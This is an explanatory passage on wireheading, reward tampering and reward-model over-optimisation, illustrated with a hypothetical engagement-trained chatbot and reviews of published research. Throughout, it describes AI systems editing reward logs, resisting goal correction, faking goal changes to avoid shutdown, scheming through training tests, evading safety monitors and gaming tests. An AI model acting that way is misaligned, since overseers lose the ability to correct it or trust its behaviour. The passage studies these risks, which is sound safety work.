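A chatbot that scored these plans by the log would break in, but one that scored them by real conversations would keep talking. The million in the log would not be real conversations, and breaking in would mean ten fewer real ones. Omohundro's chess program leaves its count of wins alone for the same reason. Later work examines exactly which agents would reason this way and what they might still do wrong.

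### Judging a change before making it

The chatbot could also leave the log alone and rewrite its own goal so that an empty chat window counted as a perfect conversation. Its new goal would then be fully met. Whether it would make the change depends on whether it judges the plan by its old goal or its new one.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three agents that can rewrite their own utility functions at any step. Let u₁ be the agent's utility function at the start, u₂ the one it has after its first step, and so on, and let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the history up to each step. A "hedonistic" agent scores a plan as

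u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

It judges each future moment by the goal it will have by then, so its best plan is to adopt a function that gives 1 to everything. If γ is 0.9, that plan scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is the maximum. A "realistic" agent scores the same plan as

u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

and takes into account that its altered self will behave differently. If the altered chatbot would never talk to anyone, the plan scores 0. The paper proves that a realistic agent will go on acting optimally by its original goal, even if it can modify itself in any way it likes. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent discovers that it can type a command into the game's text interface that fixes its utility at 1 forever. The hedonistic agent types it. The realistic agent does not, because its future self would then play worse chess.

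The remaining agent, which the paper calls "ignorant", judges by its present goal but doesn't realise that a modification will change what it does later. It is indifferent to rewriting itself and might ruin itself by accident. Judging by its present goal therefore protects an agent only if it also foresees how a modification would change its behaviour.

The proof covers changes to the utility function, but not to the information the function receives. A realistic chess agent might still alter the program that displays the board. Most of the designs that follow are attempts to address this problem.

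### Goals about histories and goals about the world

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) defines observation-utility agents, which use no reward signal. Such an agent has a fixed utility function U over whole histories of actions and observations. It scores each action by summing P(h | action) × U(h) over every possible history h. The agent gains nothing by raising a reward number, because the formula contains no reward.

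An agent that judges by its present goals may still gain by faking its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which used the delusion box, had a utility function that depended only on its observations. A function that also depends on actions could give a low score to any history in which the agent broke into the log. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed way of behaving reliably does the task, since the function can reward only that behaviour. But a designer who could specify that behaviour in such detail would usually find it easier to program it directly.

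Hibbard's model-based utility functions are more practical. The agent first learns a model of its environment from what it does and observes, and then computes utility from the model:

u(h) = Σ(z) P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here q is the learned model and z is one possible course of events behind the observations. The agent scores each z and weights that score by how probable z is given the history. Hibbard compares this with thinking about his dogs. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are rather than what he can currently see.

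In one of his examples, an agent watches a switch that keeps its position for four steps and is then reset at random. The agent earns 1 whenever it has correctly predicted the switch's position one step ahead, and it can replace its view of the switch with any picture it likes. If it watches the real switch, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it replaces its view, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves its view alone.

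That reason disappears in a perfectly predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to look. Hibbard also demonstrates the idea with examples but does not prove it for agents in general. The harder problem is that designers have to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, then hope the description picks out the right thing in it. "People in conversation" might match nothing in the chatbot's model, or it might match "accounts exchanging messages", which bots can do as well as people.

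### Reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function. Designers then don't have to write the goal down, but the obvious version of the agent still wireheads.

Suppose a chess agent can either keep a neutral position or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to the correct theory, in which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to a perverse theory, in which losing is worth +1. Both theories value the neutral position at 0. If the agent loses and makes its sensor show a reward of 1, only the perverse theory fits that reading. The agent predicts that it will then be certain that losing is good, so it scores the plan at 1 and chooses to lose.

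To fix this, Everitt and Hutter allow only actions after which the rewards the agent expects to observe match those its theories of the goal predict. The agent then can't expect an action to shift its beliefs about the goal in a chosen direction. They compare this to looking in a fridge for milk. Seeing milk should make you think there is milk, but deciding to look should not, and holding up a picture of milk while you look would be cheating. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

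They also tested this in a toy model with 20 states, where the reward sensor could be accurate, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. Under most settings, the rule left the other agent with only states where the sensor was accurate. However, the proof covers only one action followed by one reward, and designers must supply some situations in which they know the sensor is accurate. A chatbot makes many decisions, and earlier ones can affect whether later evidence is accurate.

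### Separate paths to a false reward

The 2021 analysis by Everitt and colleagues puts these designs into one framework using causal influence diagrams, which have arrows from each thing to whatever it can affect. Simplified, the paths from an agent's action to its reward are:

- **Doing the task:** action → state of the world → reward
- **Tampering with the function:** action → reward function → reward
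- **Tampering with the inputs:** action → sensors → observation → reward

An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from one of its actions to its reward. So a designer who removes every such path removes the reason, however capable the agent is. Such a path makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one.

Under current-reward-function optimisation, an agent can't directly raise its score by changing its reward function. At step k, it predicts future states and scores them all with the function it has now. It maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), where Sₜ is the state at a later step t and Θₖ is the current setting of the function. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), which it can raise by changing later settings.

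The agent may still have an indirect reason to influence its reward function, since a change to the function would alter its later actions, which affect the world. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also walk onto tiles that change the rewards.

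An ordinary reward maximiser sets both payments to 1 and collects everything. An agent that judges by its current reward function, and accounts for how a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks. A version that plans as though its current function will always control its actions neither seeks nor avoids correction, so it passes the user, accepts the change and collects diamonds.

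This last agent closely resembles the "ignorant" agent of the 2016 paper, but here its ignorance is useful. An agent that doesn't foresee the effect of a change won't resist its designers, though it won't protect its goal from accidents either. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the goal or to let the designers change it.

One way to remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its inputs is Hibbard's idea of computing reward from the agent's beliefs. A self-driving car with a faulty GPS receiver would then get no reward for appearing to have arrived if it knew that it had not. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly. One model might record 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a function that worked with one would reward the opposite behaviour in the other. If the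 function misinterprets some beliefs, the agent may be able to get reward by adopting those beliefs. *AGI will have learnt utility functions* describes a similar danger when the evaluator is an imperfect neural network, because a planner will search for situations that the network wrongly rates highly.

### The experience machine and the pill

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a close human parallel to wireheading, a machine that would give a person wonderful experiences while cutting them off from the real world. Everitt and Hutter remark that an agent maximising reward would enter the machine, but an agent maximising a utility function over the state of the world would not.

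Brian Tomasik (2014) imagines a version of the machine that makes users believe that they, their family and the whole world are perfectly happy. He points out that a parent who entered would satisfy their goal of being happy themselves, but nobody would be looking after the children. The parent can know in advance that the machine will remove all their worry and still refuse, because they want the children to be all right.

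In the causal diagram, the machine corrupts the inputs to the function, but a pill that altered the parent's values would corrupt the function itself. The parent might then see the neglected children clearly and not care. Hibbard (2013) says in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that he avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because he expects that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife.

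The parent, like people who turn down heroin, refuses because they already care about something else, so these cases don't show that intelligence alone produces refusal. People also accept milder versions of the machine, and Everitt and colleagues list virtual reality among the ways we already fool our sense of reward.

### Tomasik's argument

Tomasik goes further and suggests that AIs may rarely wirehead. A simple learner could not work out how, although it might stumble on the equivalent of a drug, as when a light-seeking robot presses itself against a bulb forever. A sophisticated AI with beliefs about the world would know how to wirehead, but would also see that doing so would leave its present goals unmet. It might even take great care not to wirehead by accident.

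He thinks the difference is roughly whether the agent evaluates an action before or after the action has changed the agent. He proposes keeping the part of an AI that forms beliefs separate from the part that chooses actions, so the AI can't choose what to believe. Any improvement to either part would first have to pass a test run by the unmodified system.

Tomasik's two kinds of agent leave out a third possibility, a system that is clever enough to tamper but still cares about its reward signal. For that system, more intelligence only makes tampering easier. Tomasik defines his sophisticated AIs as ones that pursue goals in the outside world, so his argument assumes much of what is in dispute. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, make the same point by inferring an AI's goal from its behaviour. If an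 AI that seemed to want some result X tampers with the internal meter that measures X, they conclude that its goal was a high reading all along. On that view, "an agent that wants X will not wirehead" is close to true by definition, and the open question is what the agent wants.

Tomasik also relies on the fact that people can't believe things at will, because the brain gives them no direct conscious control over their beliefs. A program that can edit its own memory may have that control. People can still change their beliefs indirectly, and Tomasik gives the example of joining a cult in the expectation of coming to believe its teachings. He calls his argument speculative and says he has heard of real AIs that wireheaded themselves. Lenat's H59 belongs with the robot and the bulb rather than with those AIs, because it had no model of the world and no plan.

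### When people supply the goal

Judging by present goals causes a problem when an agent is still learning what its goal should be. *Value learners and wireheading*, an essay on another of Dewey's designs, describes a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether its customer is at home or at work. Suppose the two are equally likely, a correct delivery scores 1, and checking subtracts 0.05. If the drone judged by its present mixture of goals, either destination would score 0.5 whatever it found out, so checking would just lower the score to 0.45. It has to judge by the goal it will have after checking, which gives the plan to check and then deliver a score of 0.95.

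Dewey's value learner judges by its future goal, weighting possible utility functions according to the history it expects. The risk is that such an agent may try to choose what that goal will be. The essay suggests asking whether the AI would press a magic button that rewrote human brains. An AI of this kind might press it if people supply the updates to its goal and pressing the button would lead them to supply an easier goal. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) analyses when agents would manipulate their own learning in this way and describes an "indifferent" agent that would not.

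Another remedy is to make the AI's goal whatever people would have said if it had followed some harmless fixed policy. The AI then gains nothing by changing their minds. Everitt and colleagues note that the AI may still have an incentive to find out what the user would have said, and could do so by forcibly interrogating them. It may also ignore a sincere correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

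The magic button is plausible for a chatbot because it talks to the people whose approval trains it. Flattery and dependence already change what users say they want. A more capable chatbot might persuade them that all they had ever wanted from it was conversations with machines, and then treat their agreement as evidence about its goal.

### Reasons to change a goal

An agent that judges only by its present goal may still sometimes have reason to replace it. Miller and colleagues think this usually requires three conditions: the agent expects that adopting a new goal would serve the old one better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goal.

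In one example, an AI that wants only paperclips realises that its programmers are about to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. It therefore changes its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and lets them see the change. It will make fewer paperclips than if it were left free to pursue its original goal, but more than if it were switched off. Bargaining can also give an agent a reason to change its goals. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would visibly rather get nothing than accept less than $80 will probably get $80, unless the other has made itself just as stubborn.

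Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption would fail for a chatbot whose operators could inspect its goals. In principle, this exception is hopeful, because a chatbot that cared nothing for its users might make itself care so that its operators would keep it running. But it would gain more by faking the change if it could do so without being caught. Miller and colleagues also say that an AI far more powerful than everyone around it would not need to change its goal to influence others, and a superintelligent chatbot might be that powerful.

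### The goal that survives

An agent that judges changes by its present goals would resist improvements to a bad goal for the same reason it would resist wireheading. The version of Mink that cages people would refuse to edit its log, because false entries would not give it any captive users. It would also refuse to become kinder, because a kinder Mink would let its captives go. Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic agent would resist designers who tried to correct a mistaken utility function, and that safety against self-modification is "of little consolation" if the original function is bad.

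A goal that refers to the world does not necessarily protect people. Suppose a chatbot values conversations that show signs of enthusiasm, whoever is taking part. It could hold 100 such conversations with people, or build a million artificial partners and hold one with each. The artificial partners and the conversations would be real, so the chatbot would not be deceiving anyone, including itself, or tampering with its reward signal. By its present goal, the plan without people is 10,000 times better. The chatbot would count the absence of people as a loss only if its goal gave weight to people themselves, and they would be safe only if the goal also gave weight to how they lived.

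## Whether training by reward makes a system want reward

A chatbot that values real conversations leaves the company's log alone, while one that values the number in the log edits it. Whether engagement training would produce the first kind or the second depends on how reward changes a network's weights. Researchers disagree about this partly because they have different systems in mind. Some picture a network that reacts to each situation and stops learning when the company releases it. Others picture an agent that plans ahead, knows how its makers train it, or keeps learning from its users.

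### What a single update does

The basic method is the policy gradient. Suppose the chatbot gives reply a in situation s, and the conversation earns reward R. The training program then changes the weights as follows:

θ ← θ + α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's weights, and π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to that reply. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The baseline b is usually an average reward for similar conversations, and α is a small number that sets the step size.

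A toy chatbot might have a single weight θ, flattering the user with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise giving a plain answer. At θ = 0 it flatters half the time, and the gradient term for flattery is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If a flattering chat beats the baseline by 9 minutes and the learning rate α is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the chance of flattery rises from 50% to about 61%. The training calculation uses the 9 to change the weight, but the chatbot never has to represent that number.

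The rule has no term for the reward an untried action would have earned. Suppose the chatbot has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking into the log in each training conversation. A training run of a million conversations would contain 0.001 break-ins on average, so about 999 runs in 1,000 would contain none. In those runs, training would do nothing to strengthen log-editing, even if a single edit were worth a million minutes.

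That calculation depends heavily on what the network can do before reward training begins. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes gives a partly made-up example of a language model attempting a difficult proof. Its chance of success might be 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after it has learned to imitate human text, and 30% after all its reward training. Imitation raises the chance by a far larger factor than reward training does, and it makes a practically impossible act one that the model will sometimes try. If imitation likewise raised the chance of a break-in to one in 10,000, a million conversations would contain about 100 break-ins, and each success would make the next more likely.

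The same weights produce many actions, so strengthening one action can change the probability of another that the network has never tried. A model that has often been rewarded for exploiting small loopholes in its tests may become more likely to look for a large one.

### Reward as a cause of habits

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner builds on this picture of training and suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something pleasant that any system would want. In his example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The AI's network is processing trash and cans as it works, so the button strengthens its habits of recognising trash, grabbing it and putting it away. Suppose the AI later learns what the button does. Pressing it would make the AI more likely to press it again, but its training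 hasn't made that outcome attractive. If the AI plans for clean rooms, it can also foresee that a habit of pressing the button would leave the trash on the floor.

One reply is that the AI might think early on "putting trash away will bring reward", and that training would strengthen this thought. Turner answers that if the room has a blue wall, the AI could equally think "putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue", and asks why single out either thought in advance. Training that selects for reward also selects for whatever reliably goes with it, such as reaching the can quickly.

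Textbook theorems show that some learning methods end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but Turner points out that these theorems assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive. If they applied to people, everyone would eventually go to the other side of the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but denies that real training makes systems more like AIXI.

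He concedes that a person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may come to care more about reward itself. He also thinks an AI that happened to hit the button early in training would probably hit it again, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee the effects. He expects intelligent agents to have some weaker desire for reward alongside their main values. He had not yet analysed language models that learn from human text before any reward training, as today's chatbots do. His argument is convincing against the idea that reward training must produce a reward-seeker, but it is weaker as a forecast about any particular system.

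Ringer (2022), in *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*, makes a similar case by describing training from the network's point of view. If a model in training were conscious, it would wake with no memories, act for a while, fall unconscious, and wake again slightly changed. Ringer compares training to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the others. The trainer eventually has dogs that sit on command, without having rewarded any dog with a biscuit.

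Ringer goes too far in concluding that, because the model never sees the reward, its learned goal obviously won't be "get more reward". People want things they will never observe, such as a good reputation after their death, and a language model can read about reward functions without receiving a reward. Designers can also feed the reward to the model as an input, as one of Ringer's readers noted, although the usual methods don't.

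Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, has suggested that wireheading is unlikely because a model would have to learn to value the actual transistors that store its reward, which no natural environment seems likely to teach it. He contrasts this with many other kinds of reward gaming and tampering. But a chatbot that cared about its score in some looser sense could alter the transistors to raise it. In the same discussion, Hubinger allowed that the human brain may give credit only to the thoughts closest to a rewarded action, but guessed that an advanced AI's training would also credit the high-level goals behind the action. If one of those goals were "find out what scores well", training would strengthen it too.

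### Aiming at reward without having tampered

A model can practise aiming at reward for years without touching the machinery that computes it. Suppose a coding model often considers what the tests will check before it writes a program. Whenever this improves its score, the policy gradient strengthens the habit. If the model later discovers that it can alter the tests, the same habit may lead it to do so. The one-in-a-billion calculation is no reassurance here, because training has strengthened the habit of working out what the grader will reward, which the model has done in nearly every episode.

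Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, stresses that reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. The circling boat in CoastRunners hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A model that decides not to fake its test results because it expects another grader to catch it is seeking reward without hacking it. It behaves exactly as the developers wanted, so they would not find the motive in their records.

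Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, argued in 2022 that a model which understood its own training would learn to "play the training game", doing whatever its human raters would score highly, including deceiving them. Ringer once considered this certain and now considers it possible, provided that training first produces a model with goals. Richard Ngo and colleagues also listed the feedback process itself among the things a model might learn to care about. Cotra's argument relies on errors in the grading. If the tests are wrong for 20 tasks in every 1,000, a model that writes what users want passes 980, while one that aims at the tests can pass all 1,000, so training favours aiming at the tests on those 20 tasks.

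Varied training strengthens the case that a system will come to want reward, because every task has a reward, while features such as blue walls and trash cans appear in only some tasks. Turner acknowledges that training one system on tasks as varied as solving mazes and writing sonnets may strengthen thoughts about reward in all of them, but strengthen each task-specific habit only in its own task. He adds that such training selects just as strongly for a system that simply does all those tasks.

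### Which motives survive training

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, put these arguments into one framework. A motive gains influence over an AI to the extent that the behaviour it produces leads training to strengthen it. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. Three kinds of motive could do as well as possible in that training:

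- **Fitness-seeking:** the AI wants reward, or something else close to whatever makes training preserve its motives.
- **Scheming:** the AI wants something long-term, such as paperclips, and earns reward so that it will have influence later.
- **A patchwork:** the AI has many narrower motives, each useful in some situations, which together earn full reward.

The motive that the developers intended does slightly worse than all of these wherever the reward is flawed.

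Training strengthens an AI's motive to raise the reward recorded in a log file if the AI's best way to raise it is to pass more tests. If the AI instead edits the file, and training uses a separate copy of the reward, the edit earns no reward and the motive gains no influence. By that reasoning, a company could unknowingly train a chatbot to care about the log, so long as the chatbot couldn't reach the file during training. The chatbot might first edit the file after release, when no further training would weaken the motive.

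In a footnote, Mallen and Shlegeris mention another possible product of training, which they call a "wireheader". Despite the name, it cares about patterns of activity inside its own network that training has tied to reward, not about the reward signal. It would choose to enter an experience machine. This kind of system closely matches the version of Mink with the internal engagement detector.

Several motives can earn full reward, so which one a system ends up with depends on other factors. "Get reward" is a single rule that works everywhere and may take few parameters to store. Long-term goals are far more numerous, which favours scheming if training picks roughly at random among the motives that fit. But a schemer has to work out each time why earning reward serves its long-term goal, and training may favour systems that skip this step. A system that relies on a patchwork of habits is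 faster still. Joe Carlsmith has examined many of these arguments in his work on scheming, but nobody knows how much weight each deserves.

Real models also fall well short of the behaviour that would earn the most reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many finish training without learning reward hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. An AI penalised early for one crude hack might never try a subtler version. The human text that a model first learned from therefore still shapes its behaviour, and makes the intended motives more likely than their fit with the reward alone would suggest.

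Developers can also test for reward-seeking, for example by credibly offering an AI high reward for doing something harmful. They could then change or discard the models that accept. A pure reward-seeker would take the offer even if it knew the consequences. A schemer would refuse in order to reach deployment, so the test could remove reward-seekers and leave schemers, which are more dangerous. Early attempts to measure reward-seeking have given mixed results, and vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker*, could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

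Mallen (2026) acknowledges in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* that the framework leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives and revises them. A superintelligence would presumably do this a lot, so the framework is probably a better guide to the chatbot at the end of training than to what it eventually becomes.

### Rules that an imperfect monitor enforces

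Training can favour some of the behaviour people fear from a reward-seeker even in a system that never thinks about reward. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule, though the monitor misses some violations. Baum wrote the analysis in response to the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack despite safety instructions that it seemed to understand.

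Suppose, using invented numbers, that success earns a reward of 1. An agent that keeps the rule succeeds half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5. An agent that breaks it succeeds 90% of the time, but the monitor catches it 20% of the time and deducts 1, so its expected reward is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Raising the penalty to 3 cuts this to 0.3, which is less than the reward for keeping the rule. But if the agent learns to hide and the monitor catches only 5% of violations, the expected reward for breaking the rule rises to 0.75, even with the higher penalty.

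Baum argues that whenever breaking a safety rule earns more reward, training can favour an agent that treats the rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what people want. More training may then make the agent less safe, because it gets better at evading the monitor. A better monitor helps, but it leaves developers in a contest with the agent in which even one loss may be unacceptable. Separate training in good behaviour may also fail, since an agent that can tell it apart from ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during that training.

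The same analysis covers motivated reasoning, which a policy gradient could reinforce even when nobody grades the reasoning. When a model writes out its thoughts before acting and then gets a high reward, the update raises the probability of everything it wrote. If it convinced itself that a rule did not apply, and then got a high reward by breaking the rule, training strengthens both the excuse and the act. As with any behavior trained by policy gradient, this can start only if the model at least occasionally breaks the rule undetected.

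### Agents that plan and go on learning

Planning weakens the exploration argument further, because a planner can choose an action it has never tried. In 2025 the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed agents that would learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable things in the world, such as profit, exam results and "likes". Byrnes (2025) argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that such agents would be far more dangerous than today's language models, whose behaviour comes largely from imitating people.

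The agents he has in mind usually plan using a learned value function, which estimates how much reward a plan will bring, rather than the reward function itself. Experience keeps the estimate roughly right for familiar plans, but the estimate may be wrong for a new one. If the new plan is to edit the reward function or copy the agent to another computer, correcting the estimate afterwards is too late.

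Learned values can work against wireheading, as when they lead people to refuse heroin. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids, and Byrnes describes this as editing one's own reward function to agree with one's values. An AI with no interest in reward might also tamper with its reward function to protect its values. For example, a chatbot that valued long philosophical conversations might tamper with its training so that its makers could not teach it to prefer small talk.

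Byrnes also thinks developers could deliberately make a planning agent want something very close to reward. In *Reward button alignment*, he imagines connecting the reward function to a physical button. After a few presses, the agent would generally want people to press it again, much as a few doses of an addictive drug make a person or animal want more. In his view, the agent would want the press itself, a visible event that comes just before the reward. The programmers could then offer to press the button in exchange for work. Byrnes thinks this is a terrible plan, because a superintelligent agent could take control of the button. His claim that developers could create this desire is compatible with Turner's essay, since Turner denies only that an AI must end up wanting the button.

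Continued learning would make the desire more exact. An agent that had formed the slightly wrong goal of having people press any red button might arrange for someone to press a different one. No reward would follow, its value function would fall, and it would soon learn that only the real button matters. A system with fixed weights would not learn this. Learning after release therefore tends to correct goal misgeneralisation by bringing the agent's goal closer to whatever its makers reward. This helps little if they reward the wrong thing, or if the agent wires its own button to the reward channel.

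Silver answers such worries by suggesting that the reward could depend partly on people's distress and happiness, so that an AI would change course when it began to upset them. Byrnes replies that the AI could then get more reward by forcing people to give happier signals, or by modifying them so that they do. A fitness assistant whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and step count might force the user to exercise, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker.

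Some of Turner's critics go further. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Systems that search ahead, such as the game-playing program MuZero, come closer to the classical picture of an agent that maximises something. But MuZero's search relies on learned estimates, so what the system pursues can still differ from what its makers reward.

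### What each view predicts for the chatbot

The predictions differ most in what the chatbot would do once it could reach the company's log and build artificial users.

| Kind of chatbot | What engagement training probably strengthens | With access to the log and artificial users |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts without planning, knows little about its training, has fixed weights | Habits that prolong chats, such as flattery | Keeps up the same habits with whoever writes to it, and ignores the log |
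| Knows how the company scores it, has fixed weights | Possibly, doing whatever it expects the score to favour | May edit the log if it still cares about the score after release |
| Plans with learned values, has fixed weights | Wanting things that came before reward, such as eager replies | Leaves the log alone, but may replace its users |
| Plans and learns after release | Wanting whatever currently raises the recorded minutes | Replaces users if the log counts artificial ones, and may come to prefer editing the log |

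A reward-seeker with fixed weights is the hardest to predict, because there may be no reward for it to seek after release. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that it might act as though it could still be in training, in which case it would keep pleasing its users. That would keep it talking to people until it worked out that training had ended, which a superintelligence might do quickly.

One version of the chatbot Mink delighted in garbled strings. It could pursue them forever if its weights were fixed. If it kept learning and the company's program didn't reward such messages, it would gradually lose interest in them, unless it had taken steps to stop the updates.

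Training on engagement alone is also less likely to make a chatbot a general reward-seeker than training on thousands of differently graded tasks. When there is only one kind of reward, a chatbot with a single narrower motive, such as keeping the other party writing, could get nearly all of it. Suppose instead that a commercial chatbot first learned to pass coding tests, solve mathematics problems and satisfy several reward models, and only then to hold users' attention. It would be more likely to become a general reward-seeker, because it might have learned that the only thing its many graders had in common was a score.

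## Learned reward models and the inputs that fool them

A company can write a short program to count the minutes a chat lasts, but not one to recognise a good reply, so it usually uses a reward model to judge replies. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can get extra reward by exploiting those mistakes. Some are so strange that the version of Mink that delighted in garbled strings seems less far-fetched.

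### How a reward model trains a chatbot

Training starts with comparisons. People see a prompt x and two replies, and pick the better one. The reward model R gives each reply a number, and training adjusts its weights to minimise a loss, which Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write as the average over all comparisons of

−log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))

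Here y₁ is the reply people chose, y₂ is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. If the chosen reply scores 2 points higher than the other, the model gives that choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 1 point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so training raises its score and lowers the other one. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged, and the scale has no natural zero or maximum.

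The chatbot then writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's weights to raise the average of

R(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this objective, π is the current chatbot and π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is there because a policy that optimises too aggressively may find outputs that score well but that people don't prefer, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

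Suppose a chatbot starts by flattering its users half the time, and the reward model gives flattery 1 point and a plain answer 0. With β = 1, a chatbot that always flattered would earn 1 point minus a penalty of 0.69, or 0.31. The best compromise is to flatter 73% of the time, which earns 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62. In general, the best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(R/β) and rescales the results to add to 1. A reply that the starting model would almost never write therefore stays rare unless its score is very high.

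### What wireheading could mean here

A released chatbot normally has no reward model attached, so it has no score to raise. Some released systems do use one, either to pick the best of several replies or, as Bukharin and colleagues mention, to moderate output. But a high score there only affects which reply the user sees and doesn't change the chatbot's weights.

Something like wireheading could still happen in other ways. During training, the chatbot can learn to write replies that the reward model overrates. It might also develop a rough internal copy of the reward model's judgement, because predicting which reply will score well helps it choose one. It might then keep pursuing high readings from that copy after release. Mink's engagement detector would be such a copy. A chatbot still in training might also interfere with the program that runs the reward model, which would be reward tampering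 in the ordinary sense. Most research on reward models concerns overrated replies and applies to an internal copy only by analogy.

### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a chatbot is optimised increasingly hard against an imperfect reward model. Paying people to judge enough replies would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons from this large model. They then optimised replies against a small model and used the large one to measure the replies' true quality.

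They defined the distance from the starting model as d = √KL. When they generated n replies and kept the one that the small model scored highest, true quality followed the curve d(α − βd). With reinforcement learning it followed d(α − β log d). Here α and β are constants that they fitted to the results, and this β is not the price in the training objective. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1 in the first curve:

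| Distance d | True quality, d(1 − 0.1d) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

Quality peaks at d = 5 and returns to its starting level at d = 10. Beyond d = 10, the company would have done better to skip this training. The small model's score keeps rising, so a company watching only that score would not notice the peak. These constants are invented, and the experiments covered a shorter range. Keeping the best of 60,000 replies raised d only to about 3.2.

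Gao and colleagues use answer length to explain the decline. If longer answers are usually better in the comparisons, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the comparisons, where the rule stops holding. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. The KL penalty did not improve quality at a given distance and acted much like stopping the training early. They also warn that their curves may not hold for a system able to manipulate its reward model deliberately. None of the models in the study could do this, though a superintelligent chatbot presumably could.

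### What later work has changed

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much extra comparisons help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The best attainable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developers allow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the best attainable improvement by only about 41%. Each extra unit of divergence requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons, and a developer who allows the extra divergence without collecting those comparisons risks over-optimisation.

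The rule fitted the results closely for reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model rather than training a chatbot, and their judge was again a model, not a person. If the rule holds more widely, collecting more ratings may not be enough to keep a very powerful optimiser doing what people want.

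Collecting fresh comparisons as the chatbot changes helps slow over-optimisation, but Wang and colleagues report that the gains shrink with each round. They add that evaluators with better reasoning aren't necessarily harder to fool.

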